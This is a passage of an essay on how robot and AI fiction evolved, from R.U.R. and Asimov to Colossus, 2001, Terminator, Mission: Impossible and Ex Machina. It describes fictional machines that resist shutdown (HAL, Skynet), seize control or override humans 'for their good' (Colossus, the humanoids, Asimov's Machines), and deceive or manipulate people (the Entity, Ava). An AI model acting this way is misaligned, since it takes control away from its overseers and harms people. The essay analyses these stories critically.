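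In *"R.U.R." at St. Martin's* (1923), a review in The Spectator, the London critic who signed as Tarn took little interest in symbolism and said nothing about Bolsheviks or the working class. Tarn thought the play disappointing as a play of ideas but extraordinarily good as melodrama, and spent much of the review on how irritating Helena was. Tarn also objected that burning one manuscript of the formula should not matter, because a company that makes Robots by the hundred thousand would own at least a hundred printed copies.

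A syndicated American newspaper article of October 1922, reproduced in Gizmodo's *The Robot is a Terrible Creature (1922)*, warned that "we're all goners" if anybody like Henry Ford started making Robots. It also joked that a Robot stenographer would never chew gum or ask for a raise. Nevada State Journal's *Russians at Large* (1922) mistook Čapek for a Russian, described his inventor as going into "the Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale", and attributed the play's gloom to Russian history and vodka. It connected the play with Russia but hardly interpreted the Robots as Bolsheviks.

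### From flesh to metal

The word "Robot" spread faster than the play's plot, and people used it without caring what a Robot was made of. Broun, who had seen the play, told his readers in October 1922 that a Robot was "a mechanical man". In May 1923 a reader of the Chicago Tribune wrote that any "Robot" who believed in a commercialized press must have a screw loose, though Čapek's Robots have livers and nerves rather than mechanical parts. The metal robot was therefore already a figure of speech when the actors in New York and Chicago still had angular haircuts and wore plain uniforms of grey tops and black trousers.

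The Robots gradually became metallic on stage. In Berlin in 1923, the designer Friedrich Kiesler surrounded the actors with a huge mechanical set, distorted their voices, and used mirrors and film projection. According to Engelsberg Ideas, the actors could watch Robot bricklayers and accountants at work through a window of projected film. Catalano thinks Kiesler's set decisively influenced how artists of the 1920s pictured machines. In Paris in 1924, the Robots wore helmets that made them look like firemen. The metal costumes that Čapek disliked had reached New York by 1929, and in 1938 the BBC gave its television Robots metallic helmets and shoulder pads.

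Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) featured the most famous early metal robot. In a city of the future, workers tend machines underground while the rich live in towers above them. An inventor builds a metal woman and gives her the face of Maria, a preacher who urges the workers to be patient. The city's master wants to use the double to destroy the workers' trust in Maria. The false Maria incites the workers to wreck the machines, which floods their homes. They burn her at the stake, and her metal body shows again. In March 1927, Mordaunt Hall of The New York Times listed the film's elements as including a sermon on capital and labour, "an R.U.R. idea" and a bit of *Frankenstein*.

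The robot in *Metropolis* is metal, but the film is about a workers' uprising, which complicates any simple account in which flesh stood for revolution and metal for unemployment. The workers are human, and the robot is the agitator who misleads them. Lang had separated the artificial being from the rebellious labour force, whereas Čapek's Robots were both.

Later that year engineers began to supply real machines. In October 1927 the American company Westinghouse announced Televox, a switching device that responded to sounds sent down a telephone line. It was a small box on top of a bigger one, but according to Sun's *How the Image of "Robot" Changed in Japanese Modernism Period*, the New York Times ran a drawing of a figure with arms and legs reading a thermometer and mending machinery. Televox's inventor, R. J. Wensley, protested in January 1928 that journalists had given it powers it did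 not have. The next month Westinghouse presented a Televox with limbs and a face, like the robot the newspapers had drawn, and had it unveil a portrait of George Washington.

In September 1928, a metal figure called Eric opened an exhibition in London with a short speech. Eric looked like a suit of armour and had "R.U.R." written across its chest. A writer for Popular Science Monthly used the occasion to assure readers that there were no grounds for expecting scientific robots to revolt like the ones in Čapek's play. The writer also believed that Čapek's original robots were machines.

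Soviet artists made the same change. Aleksei Tolstoy's *Revolt of the Machines* (1924) resembled *R.U.R.* so closely that it led to an accusation of plagiarism and several lawsuits. In 1935 the director Aleksandr Andrievsky made a film featuring giant mechanical robots with "R.U.R." on their chests. News of a Moscow film with mechanical robots provoked Čapek's newspaper protest that year.

In Japan, ideas about what robots stood for changed within a few years. The Tsukiji Little Theatre in Tokyo staged R.U.R. in 1924 under a title meaning "artificial human", and writers in a popular science magazine argued over whether chemists could ever make a living person. After the mechanical robots Televox and Eric appeared, Japanese magazines wrote about machines instead. In 1929 the critic Kitamura Kihachi recalled that the Tokyo production's treatment of labour had been interesting, but he now found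 it musty. The dream of an artificial person seemed much more real to him by then.

In Japan, the biologist Nishimura Makoto dismissed Western robots as artificial slaves. He built his own, called Gakutensoku, for an exhibition in 1928 and gave it a crown of leaves, a pen and a changing expression. According to *Japan's Robots*, he drove it with air pressure because that made its movements more human than a motor would.

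### A machine that takes the job

American labour writers greeted Televox with sarcasm. One in Labor Age predicted that such workers would be "a docile lot", and that employers could save the money they spent on company unions and spies. The electrical workers' journal printed a mock interview in which Mr Televox admits that he can't think for himself, but says "that will save me from ever getting persecuted for originating a new idea".

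These jokes were still about obedience, and at first cartoonists used them to portray human workers as machines. A 1926 drawing showed members of a company union with wires running from their heads to a box marked "Talk" and "Stop". Another, from 1927, showed Ford's workers as clockwork dolls having their springs replaced to suit a five-day week, beside a cabinet with drawers for spare moods and opinions.

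In the Depression the robot more often stood for the machine that had replaced workers. Economists and campaigners spoke of technological unemployment, meaning jobs lost to machinery. In 1931 the American Federation of Musicians paid for advertisements against the recorded sound that was pushing its members out of cinemas. The advertisements condemned "the Robot" and its sponsors for replacing real culture with "canned music". This robot harms musicians by doing what the cinema owner bought it to do, not by rebelling.

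Hyacinthe Dubreuil, a Frenchman who had worked in American factories, thought Americans were starting to fear what they had always praised. In *Robots or Men?* (1930) he wrote that they expected the Robot to take over all labour at any moment and leave them to "drowse in rocking chairs and smoke interminable pipes". He was joking, but this is very close to what happens to humanity in *R.U.R.* before the Robots attack.

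In July 1933, under the heading "Not Čapek's Robot", a writer at The New York Times described how the word "robot" had changed. It had once meant men reduced "to the status of machines", and now it meant "machines raised almost to the level of humanity". Higbie gives two explanations. Labour writers had succeeded in discrediting the picture of workers as a mindless horde, and business had the money and reach to change how people imagined industry. Both are plausible, but cartoons and advertisements can't show which mattered more. Televox, Eric and *Metropolis* all came before the crash of October 1929, so people already knew the metal robot when the Depression's mass unemployment gave them a new reason to fear it.

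Companies, meanwhile, tried to make robots likeable. At the 1939 World's Fair in New York, Westinghouse exhibited Elektro, a robot that smoked cigarettes. It responded to the rhythm of spoken commands and told jokes from gramophone records, according to the Computer History Museum.

Within about fifteen years of the Prague premiere, people who feared workers, people who feared employers and people who feared for their jobs had all seen their fears in R.U.R. Čapek had put all of these into the play, and audiences picked out whatever worried them at the time. In the late 1930s the Federal Theatre, a government programme that employed out-of-work actors, recommended it as a play against war.

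The older meaning, in which the robots stood for people, never quite disappeared. When Germany occupied the Czech lands in March 1939, a New York Times writer said that the Nazis were turning Čapek's own people into robots. Lee Strasberg revived *R.U.R.* on Broadway in 1942 as a drama about the war. The New York Public Library's *Robot Dawn* (2012) quotes a passage from that revival expressing hope for a world shaped by free people and not by "the wound-up robots of the slave states".

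## How did later stories make obedient machines dangerous?

When the American writer Isaac Asimov began writing about robots in 1939, he was already tired of the plot of *R.U.R.* and its many imitations. In a 1964 introduction he mocked it by repeating the sentence "robots were created and destroyed their creator" over and over. He presented himself as a pioneer in abandoning that plot. SF Encyclopedia's *Frankenstein Monster* finds this a little disingenuous, because several writers had published stories about likeable robots before him. One of these stories, "I, Robot", by two brothers who wrote as Eando Binder, appeared in January 1939. Asimov's first collection of robot stories later had the same title.

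Asimov agreed that knowledge could be dangerous, but he thought engineers would handle the danger as they always had, by adding safeguards such as hilts on knives and banisters on stairs. In *The Complete Robot*, he recalled that he came to see a robot "as neither Menace nor Pathos" and began to treat robots as industrial products with safety features.

Asimov's safety features became the Three Laws of Robotics, which grew out of a conversation with his editor, John W. Campbell, in December 1940. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

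A robot that follows these rules can't revolt as Čapek's Robots do, so the trouble in Asimov's stories comes from the rules themselves and from careless orders. Christoph Arnold's golem also killed its maker while obeying him, but because of its size, not the wording of the order.

### A casual order on Mercury

Asimov (1950) reprinted "Runaround" in *I, Robot*. This March 1942 story was the first to include all three Laws. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, have just arrived at an abandoned mining station on Mercury. The equipment that protects them from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it hasn't come back. Donovan tracks its radio signal and finds it has circled the pool four times in two hours. When the men ride out to meet it, Speedy staggers, wants to play games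 and recites Gilbert and Sullivan.

Powell works out that nothing in Speedy has broken. Each Law produces a "potential" in a robot's brain, which works like a push of a certain strength. An order normally outweighs self-preservation easily. But Donovan gave his order casually, so its push was weak, and Speedy is so expensive that the manufacturer made the Third Law, self-preservation, unusually strong. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes the iron that makes up most of Speedy's body.

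The order pushes Speedy toward the pool with the same strength everywhere, while the danger pushes it back harder as it gets closer. Speedy therefore advances when it is far from the pool and retreats when it is close. At the distance where the two pushes are equal, it runs in a circle around the pool. This balance explains why Speedy keeps its distance, but not why it keeps running.

The engineers first try to increase the danger. They have two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy, because the acid gives off carbon monoxide when it is hot. Speedy backs away from the gas and towards the men, but returns to its circle when the gas drifts off. Powell realises that strengthening either push will only change the size of the circle, so he needs the First Law, which outweighs both. He walks out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for about twenty minutes and calls to Speedy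 that he is dying. The robot comes to its senses and carries him into the shade. Donovan then sends it to a different pool, this time with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and it is back in 42 minutes.

The men lost control of Speedy when Donovan worded his order, hours before either of them noticed. Powell says afterwards that it wasn't the robot's fault. An old robot that Powell had been riding causes a smaller problem. It can't move unless a person is sitting on its shoulders, a restriction its makers added to reassure a nervous public. When it sees that Powell is in danger, it walks towards him without a rider and ignores his order to stop. Asimov plays this for comedy, but a robot that has to protect people can't always obey an order to leave them alone.

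### A fear with some justification

That problem became serious in "Little Lost Robot", published in March 1947. People at a research base work near low levels of radiation that are harmless to them over short periods but destroy a robot's brain. Robots keep rushing in to rescue them and being destroyed, so the government has the manufacturer secretly build a few robots with only half of the First Law. These robots may not harm a human being, but they may stand by while one comes to harm.

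A tired physicist swears at one of these robots and tells it to go lose itself. It obeys by hiding among 62 robots that look exactly like it. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, wants to destroy all 63 if she can't identify it. Her colleague Peter Bogert calls this her "Frankenstein Complex", the first use of the phrase according to SF Encyclopedia. Asimov later used the phrase to mean an unreasoning fear of robots. But Bogert also concedes that the fear "has a certain justification", since it is the reason for having a First Law.

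Calvin's argument is close to what Radius says in *R.U.R.* "All normal life, Peter, consciously or otherwise, resents domination", she says, especially by an inferior, and robots are stronger than people and in some ways cleverer. She also describes how the altered robot could kill. It could drop a heavy weight above a man without breaking any rule, because it knew it was quick enough to catch the weight. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it.

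Calvin's first tests fail because the robot is clever. When a weight falls towards a man in a chair, all 63 robots jump up to save him, including the one that doesn't have to. When she puts what the robots believe are deadly electric cables in the way, all 63 stay seated, because the lost robot has persuaded the others that dying on the way would save nobody. She finally catches it with a trick involving radiation, and it moves to attack her. She thinks only the remains of the First Law held it back. So Asimov kept the old rebellion in his stories, but it could happen only when the First Law failed.

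### Safe from everything

Four months later, in 1947, the same magazine, Astounding Science Fiction, printed Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands." Its robots, called humanoids, have a single rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." Nobody has weakened this rule, and the humanoids follow it perfectly.

Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, finds that the humanoids have opened a shop there. They offer free trials, and one of them politely asks him to sign over his business. When he says he would rather look after himself and his family, it answers that this is impossible, because men no longer need to care for themselves. One of his salesmen resigns after his new humanoid tells him he needn't work. When Underhill runs a red light, a humanoid catches up with him to explain that driving is too dangerous for people and that every car will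 soon have a humanoid driver. It adds that the police will be unnecessary once "every human being is completely supervised".

The humanoids reason that almost anything a person does might cause an injury and that a humanoid could do it more safely, so a humanoid must do it instead. Later they rebuild Underhill's house with doors he can't open and take away the kitchen knives. His small daughter gives up music because they play better than she ever will. The humanoids also count unhappiness as harm, and they perform brain surgery on people who stay unhappy.

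According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be the man who made the humanoids. He had lived through a terrible war and did not trust people with such powerful servants, so he made sure that nobody could alter the directive. People therefore lost control long before the humanoids reached Underhill's town. Sledge tries to destroy the central brain that runs them all, but fails. The humanoids operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful and convinced that a brain tumour had made him imagine he invented them. Underhill hurriedly assures a humanoid that he is perfectly happy.

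Williamson's directive and Asimov's Laws make the same basic demands, according to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*. The directive doesn't mention self-preservation, but the humanoids protect themselves anyway because they couldn't serve or guard anybody if destroyed. Both writers put protection above obedience, Asimov openly and Williamson in practice. A strict reading of the First Law could therefore produce Williamson's world, and Asimov's robots that rescued physicists from harmless radiation were already behaving like humanoids. His robots mostly avoid this because they don't usually count small risks as harm, although the wording of the Law would allow them to.

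Williamson wrote the story just after the Second World War. He told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that it came from a feeling, after the atomic bomb, that technology made with the best intentions might end in disaster. His notes described the theme as a perfect machine that would prove "perfectly destructive". Much later he also traced the story to his first three years, spent on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother was so afraid of scorpions and mountain lions that she kept him in his crib too long. He thought this gave him a lasting distrust of "benevolent protection". He was recalling his infancy some seventy years later, so this may be hindsight, but it fits a story in which the prisoner can't find anybody to hate because the captors are kind.

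In the sequel, *The Humanoids*, rebels try to add a clause to the directive to stop the humanoids from helping or restraining anyone against his will, "for men must be free" (quoted in Libertarian Futurist Society, 2007), but the plan doesn't go as they hoped. Williamson had intended a tragic ending, told by people the humanoids had brainwashed into believing they were happy. He told McCaffery that about fifty newspapers reviewed the book and no two reviewers understood the ending the same way.

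### Ruling for humanity's sake

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) ends similarly, but its heroine welcomes the outcome. By the middle of the twenty-first century, four great computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, and there are no more wars. Then small things go wrong. A steel company produces too much, a canal in Mexico runs two months late, and production falls at a mercury mine in Spain. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, discovers that several people involved belong to a group that opposes the Machines. He suspects them of deliberately ignoring the Machines' instructions and wants to ban the group.

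Calvin tells him that nobody can disobey the Machines. When a manager ignores an instruction, the Machine records how far he strayed and adjusts its next advice so that his disobedience leads to the right result. She believes the errors are deliberate. The Machines serve all of humanity, so for them the First Law has become a rule against harming humanity or letting it come to harm. Economic chaos would harm humanity, and its most likely cause would be the loss of the Machines. "Their first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us", she says. They are quietly moving people who oppose them into jobs where those people can do no damage. They won't explain this, because the knowledge would hurt people's pride.

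Byerley calls this horrible, and Calvin replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!" She argues that people never had control, because they were always at the mercy of the weather, war and economic forces they didn't understand. Calvin admits that her theory is a guess, and Byerley partly sees its weakness. It treats every mistake the Machines make as proof of their wisdom, so a failing Machine would look the same as a wise one.

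Asimov turned Calvin's version into an explicit rule in *Robots and Empire* (1985). The Zeroth Law, so called because it comes before the First, forbids a robot to harm humanity or, by doing nothing, allow humanity to come to harm. It lets a robot injure one person to protect humanity. Giskard, the first robot to act on it, can't be certain he chose rightly, and the doubt destroys his brain. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), his successor Daneel admits that the rule never worked in practice. He says a robot can estimate an injury to a person but not to humanity, which is "an abstraction."

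### A computer told to prevent war

The humanoids and the Machines win by running everything well, but the computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) has nuclear missiles. In the 1970 film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American government gives it control of the whole arsenal because a machine can't panic or lose its temper. The computer's task is to defend the country and so to prevent war. Its designer, Charles Forbin, seals it inside a mountain with its own power supply and defences that kill anyone who tries to enter. The president proudly tells the public that no one can interfere with it.

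Almost at once, Colossus detects a similar computer in the Soviet Union, called Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The two machines start with simple arithmetic and are soon exchanging mathematics that no human can follow. Alarmed, both governments cut the connection. Colossus demands it back, and when they refuse, each machine fires a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link, but too late to save the Soviet target.

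From then on the two computers act as one. Forbin has technicians secretly disable the missiles during routine maintenance. Colossus lets the work go on, then explodes two missiles in their silos as punishment. In its last broadcast it announces that it was built to prevent war and has now done so. It tells people to choose between peace and plenty under its rule and the peace of death.

Colossus never abandons its instruction to prevent war. It reasons that human governments start wars, so the surest way to prevent them is to govern the humans, and that killing thousands now may stop them from killing millions later. Forbin's mistake was to specify the result he wanted and leave the means to the machine. The wording of the instruction would have mattered less if he had kept a way to correct it, but he lost control when he sealed the mountain, while Colossus was still doing exactly what he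 wanted. He also has nothing to bargain with, whereas the directors in *R.U.R.* believed they still had the secret formula in old Rossum's manuscript.

### What HAL does, and why

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three others are in hibernation. HAL tells a television interviewer that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake.

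HAL asks Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission. Bowman guesses that this is part of a psychological test, and HAL immediately reports that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts bring the part in and find nothing wrong. Mission control reports that an identical computer on Earth indicates HAL is mistaken, but HAL blames human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a space pod, where they think HAL can't hear them. They agree to disconnect HAL if it proves to be wrong, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

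HAL then kills Poole while he is outside the ship, turns off the life support of the three sleeping men and refuses to let Bowman back in. It tells him it knows about his and Poole's plan and that the mission is too important for him to put at risk. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory, piece by piece, while it pleads with him and says it is afraid. A recorded message then reveals that the mission is to investigate a sign of alien life and that, of those running the ship, only HAL knew.

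The film doesn't settle why HAL kills members of the crew. HAL may have made an honest mistake about the antenna and then killed to avoid being switched off. It may have been protecting the mission, as it claims. Or keeping the mission's purpose secret may have disturbed it, which would explain why it makes the false report during an awkward conversation about that purpose. The recorded message suggests that the secret was the cause, but no character connects it with the murders.

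Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, published a few months after the film he wrote with its director, Stanley Kubrick, attributes HAL's errors to a conflict between its design and its orders. HAL was built to give accurate information, but its orders require it to hide the truth from the crew. When the astronauts threaten to disconnect it, HAL takes this to mean death because it has never slept. It decides to remove the crew and complete the mission alone, as its orders allow in an extreme emergency. Clarke's sequel *2010* (novel 1982, film 1984) gives the same explanation and places more of the blame on the officials who ordered the secrecy.

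In Clarke's account, HAL, like Speedy, is caught between two instructions that nobody had checked against each other. But Kubrick told an interviewer that HAL had an emotional crisis because it couldn't accept evidence that it was fallible. That would make the murders closer to the one in "Moxon's Master", where the chess-playing machine seems to lose its temper. Popular accounts often present Clarke's explanation as the plot of the film, but an audience in April 1968 had no way of knowing it.

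The astronauts lose control when they plan to disconnect HAL, before it has killed anybody, because it also runs the doors, the pods and the life support. Bowman regains control only because he can work one of the ship's airlocks by hand.

### Skynet and the off switch

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) barely explains why its machines attack. Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, tells a waitress that the American military had let a computer network called Skynet manage its defences. Skynet came to regard everybody as its enemy, including the people it was supposed to defend, and started a nuclear war to get rid of them. Reese doesn't say that Skynet had a grievance or detailed instructions, or that anyone tried to switch it off.

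In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the military hands its strategic decisions to Skynet, which learns so fast that it becomes conscious within weeks. Its frightened operators try to shut it down. Skynet responds by firing missiles at Russia, because it expects the Russians to fire back and kill the people trying to stop it. People often attribute this story to the first Terminator film.

Skynet's reasoning is clear enough but has little to do with its task. It starts the war it was built to deter, whereas Colossus goes on preventing war to the end. Skynet wants to survive, and neither film explains how a defence system came to care about that more than about defence. Skynet is therefore closer to a rebel than Colossus or the humanoids are, though it isn't avenging any ill treatment. People lose control by letting the computer decide when to fire and then trying to take that power back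 while it still has the missiles.

The killer robots in the first two Terminator films follow orders rather than rebel. In the first, the robot is carrying out an order from Skynet. In the second, people have reprogrammed a similar robot to protect and obey a boy, John Connor. John makes it promise not to kill anyone, and soon afterwards it shoots a guard in the legs and reports that he will live. The joke would work in one of Asimov's stories, because the robot keeps to the exact words of its promise but misses most of what John meant.

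### A doll and a cyberweapon

*M3GAN*, which opened in American cinemas in January 2023, brings Williamson's idea into a family home. Gemma, a toy designer, suddenly becomes responsible for her orphaned niece, Cady. She gives her a lifelike robot doll and tells it to protect the girl from physical and emotional harm. The order to prevent emotional harm causes the trouble. When a neighbour's dog, a bully and then the neighbour herself upset or threaten Cady, the doll causes their deaths. Gemma gradually loses control as she lets the doll do the comforting and teaching that she finds difficult, while her employer hurries to put it on sale. The doll's obedience eventually gives way to revolt, as it stops serving Cady and declares itself to be its own user.

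The villain of the last two *Mission: Impossible* films is the Entity, an AI with no body that began as software for sabotaging computer systems. In the opening scene of *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), the crew of a Russian submarine fire at an enemy vessel that exists only on their screens, and their own torpedo turns round and sinks them. The Entity spreads through the world's banks, armies and intelligence agencies. It removes a man from security footage as he walks through an airport and imitates a friend's voice to send the hero, Ethan Hunt, the wrong way. Intelligence officers respond by copying their records onto paper.

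The Entity was made to deceive and sabotage, and it keeps doing both after escaping its makers. Unlike HAL or Colossus, it has no single location where somebody could turn it off, so people lost control as soon as it could spread by itself. The films also portray governments more cynically. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the president wants Colossus back under control because he is horrified by what it has done. In *Dead Reckoning*, nearly every government wants to capture the Entity and use it against the others, and Hunt is almost alone in wanting to destroy it.

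*The Final Reckoning* (2025) returns to the oldest fear in these computer films, a machine in control of nuclear weapons. The Entity takes over one country's arsenal after another by breaking in, whereas the governments in *Colossus* and *Terminator 2* had handed theirs over. Some of its human followers work inside the institutions trying to stop it. The American president's advisers urge her to bomb the other nuclear powers before the Entity captures her missiles too, an attack that would itself cause much of the destruction the Entity wants. She refuses. Hunt's team lure the Entity into a handheld storage device, and Hunt keeps it, although he had wanted to destroy it.

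## When do the stories take the machines' side?

Unlike HAL, Colossus and the humanoids, some fictional machines rebel because people have mistreated them, and the audience may end up hoping they win. The Binder brothers' 1939 story "I, Robot" features a mistreated robot who is more forgiving than most in later fiction. Armed men hunt the robot, Adam Link, for a death that was an accident. He retaliates at first, but then reads *Frankenstein*, understands why people fear him and gives up revenge, according to Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*.

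### Čapek's newts

Čapek returned to the workers' revolt in his novel *War with the Newts* (1936), this time with animals as the workers. A sea captain finds large, clever newts in a bay near Sumatra. He gives them knives to fight off sharks, and they bring him pearls. After his death a business syndicate breeds them by the million for underwater building work and sells them in grades, one of which is called "trash". Scientists experiment on them, and the staff of one laboratory cook and eat their trained assistant, a newt named Hans. Governments then arm the newts to guard their coasts.

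The newts multiply until they run out of shallow water. Their leader, the Chief Salamander, politely explains over the radio that they need more coastline and will have to take the continents apart to get it. He never mentions Hans. The newts want room, which is what the dictators of the 1930s said they wanted. In the last chapter, Čapek argues with himself and reveals that the Chief Salamander is really a man who was a sergeant in the First World War.

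The newts' ill treatment therefore explains readers' pity for them much better than it explains their war. The pity fades once the newts start sinking countries, but Čapek doesn't make readers pity the humans instead, whose companies keep selling the newts explosives and food until the end.

### A spider and a dove

In Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), war has poisoned the Earth, and anyone who emigrates to Mars gets a free android. A television advertisement promises a return to "the halcyon days" of the Southern states before the Civil War, offering androids as body servants or field hands. Some androids kill their owners and escape to Earth, where the bounty hunter Rick Deckard earns a fee for each one he destroys. Deckard supposes the androids want a better life, without servitude.

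Dick condemns the trade in androids, but he makes it hard to take the androids' side. They lack empathy, and the test used to identify them measures empathy. A lonely man named Isidore shelters three of them and proudly shows them a spider, a rare thing on a dying planet. One of them, Pris, snips off its legs with scissors to see whether it can walk on four. Another android pushes Deckard's goat off a roof. Yet Deckard also pities an android opera singer just before his colleague shoots her, and he finds the colleague colder than she was.

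*Blade Runner*, Ridley Scott's 1982 film of the novel, leaves out the spider's torture and the goat. Its androids, called replicants, are made of living tissue, like Čapek's Robots. The opening caption describes them as slave labour on other planets and adds that the police call killing one "retirement". Their maker, the Tyrell Corporation, gives them four years to live so that they can't develop feelings of their own. Roy Batty, a soldier, leads a small group back to Earth to ask for longer. He wants more life, which is what Radius complains of in the fuller English version of *R.U.R.*

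Batty crushes Tyrell's skull when Tyrell says that nothing can be done, then kills the gentle engineer who let him in. But the film also shows Deckard shooting an unarmed woman in the back as she runs through a row of shop windows. At the end, Deckard hangs from a roof, and the dying Batty tells him that to be a slave is to live in fear. Then Batty pulls him up, sits down with a dove in his hand and dies. Dick's androids never show that kind of mercy, and in the film it comes only when the audience is deciding what to think of Batty.

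### Who started the war?

In *The Matrix* (1999), the slaves are human. Machines grow them in pods, live off the energy of their bodies and keep their minds busy with a simulated world. Morpheus, who leads a crew of rebels, says nobody knows which side struck first, but the audience has no reason to care, since the machines are plainly the jailers.

"The Second Renaissance", a two-part animated film of 2003, shows how the war in *The Matrix* began and blames it mostly on people. A household robot called B1-66ER kills its owner, who was about to scrap it, and tells the court that it did not want to die. Its lawyer quotes *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. The court has the robot destroyed. Crowds then attack robots in the streets, in scenes that copy famous photographs of twentieth-century atrocities.

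The surviving machines set up their own country, make better cars than anyone else and twice apply to join the United Nations. Human governments refuse, blockade them and then bomb them. The machines win the war that follows. For much of the film they want only to live and trade, and the viewer will probably sympathize. The film explains the pods but doesn't excuse them. By the end, the machines are experimenting on prisoners, and their ambassador signs a peace treaty and then blows up the building.

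The Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica* are harder to defend. In the 2003 miniseries and the series that followed in 2004, people built them as workers and soldiers. They rebelled, fought a long war and vanished for forty years. They return with nuclear weapons and kill nearly everybody, leaving about 50,000 people in a fleet of spaceships. Some Cylons now look human and believe that God is on their side. The story follows the survivors, so viewers share their fear.

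The writers then make that loyalty uncomfortable. Officers of another warship, the *Pegasus*, have tortured and raped a Cylon prisoner, and justify it by calling her a machine. Popular Science's *Rise, O Machines*, an essay on robots as slaves, compares the Cylon attack with Nat Turner's 1831 rebellion in Virginia, in which enslaved people killed 57 white people, including children. The comparison fits the Cylons' rage but not their situation, because Turner was still a slave when he rebelled and the Cylons have been free for decades. The human-looking Cylons have even become owners, fitting their metal soldiers with devices that stop them thinking for themselves, until one faction removes the devices.

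### Private cruelty

Three more recent stories begin with a conflict between people and machines in a business or a household rather than a war. The HBO series *Westworld* (2016–2022) is set in a park where rich visitors can do anything to lifelike robots called hosts. The Catholic Herald (2026) contrasts it with Michael Crichton's 1973 film, a warning about depending on machines that run amok. The series is meant to make viewers identify with the hosts. Many visitors behave like slave masters, shooting and raping the hosts by day. At night, technicians repair the hosts and erase their memories.

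Some of the hosts' memories start to come back. Dolores, a rancher's daughter, comes to want freedom and then the guests' world. Maeve, who runs the brothel, threatens two technicians into raising her intelligence, but gives up her escape to look for the girl she remembers as her daughter. One of the park's founders believed that suffering would wake the hosts. Pain is the main cause of the revolt in *Westworld*, while the pain nerves Gall gave the robots in *R.U.R.* had only a doubtful connection with theirs.

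The series also complicates its uprising by having the surviving founder plan it, including his own death at a party, where Dolores shoots him. *Westworld and Marxism* agrees that the cruelty the hosts suffer makes them obvious candidates for revolution, but argues that the series confuses the social revolution Marx had in mind with a fantasy about robots. By the fourth season, a host has turned most people into obedient playthings, which gives viewers who cheered the uprising in the first season reason to reconsider.

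In *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, the head of a search company, invites a young programmer, Caleb, to his house to judge whether a robot called Ava has a mind. Nathan keeps Ava behind glass. Caleb learns that Nathan will erase her memory when he builds the next model, and watches a recording in which an earlier robot beats her own arms to pieces against a locked door. He decides to help Ava escape. Nathan later tells him that the real test was whether she could use him to get out.

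In *Ex Machina*, Ava and Kyoko, a robot servant who never speaks, stab Nathan, the man who built them. Ava then covers herself with skin from an older robot and leaves Nathan's guest, Caleb, locked inside. Until then, the film mostly shows her as Caleb sees her, as a prisoner who likes him. She may be a heartless machine that faked everything, or a captive who has no reason to trust her jailer's guest. Her actions fit both readings, and viewers can more easily want her to escape than approve of how she does it.

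*Companion* (2025) clearly takes the robot's side. Iris believes that she is Josh's girlfriend, but during a weekend by a lake she learns that she is a robot and that he controls her through his phone. He has altered her so that she can hurt people and set her up to kill a rich man who assaults her, so that he can steal the man's money and blame a faulty product. Iris takes the phone and raises her intelligence from 40 per cent to 100. She wants to live and be rid of Josh. She says at the start of the film that the two happiest moments of her life were meeting him and killing him, and few viewers will have wanted him to win.

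### More human than human

In *Enslaved Minds*, science fiction scholar Kanta Dihal (2020) explains such plots by the long history of slave revolts. People have long dreamed of a life of ease, and those who achieved it did so by making an exploited class do the work. A machine with only physical strength could replace that class without raising a moral problem. But if human slaves were right to rebel, machines with minds might be right to rebel too.

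The trouble begins when owners want a servant with the human abilities to understand them, use judgement and perhaps keep them company, but without a human being's claim to freedom. The Tyrell Corporation's motto in *Blade Runner* is "More human than human". Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, finds the same contradiction in slaveholding households, which denied that enslaved people were human yet depended on their humanity. Speaking to Molinsky in *The Robot Uprising*, a podcast about robot stories and slavery, he gave the example of *Bicentennial Man*, a film based on Asimov's work. In it, a father tells his daughters that the robot is property but that they must treat it as a person.

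This reading explains why nearly every owner has a device for getting the machines' abilities without the moral claim that comes with them. Young Rossum leaves out feelings, Tyrell sets a date of death, and the park in *Westworld* wipes memories. Josh controls Iris's intelligence with a slider on his phone, and the Cylons, once they are masters, fit inhibitors to their own soldiers. The rebellion usually starts when the device fails or somebody tampers with it.

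Hampton also teaches slave narratives and robot stories as the same sequence of events, in which a servant suffers, has a moment of enlightenment, and plans to escape or destroy the master. A Popular Science essay makes a bolder claim, that nearly all the robot stories people remember are slave revolts. Skynet and Colossus fit this claim awkwardly, so the essay calls theirs oppression stories with the roles reversed. Counting stories about tyrants as well as slaves makes the category broad enough to include almost any robot story.

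Dihal's third example, after *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner*, is Jo Walton's Thessaly trilogy, in which the goddess Athena founds Plato's ideal city and brings in robots to do the heavy work. Everyone thinks of the robots as mere tools until Socrates talks to them and one replies by planting bulbs that grow into writing. Socrates asks the robots what they want before they have killed anyone, which is rare in these stories.

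### Who plays the slave

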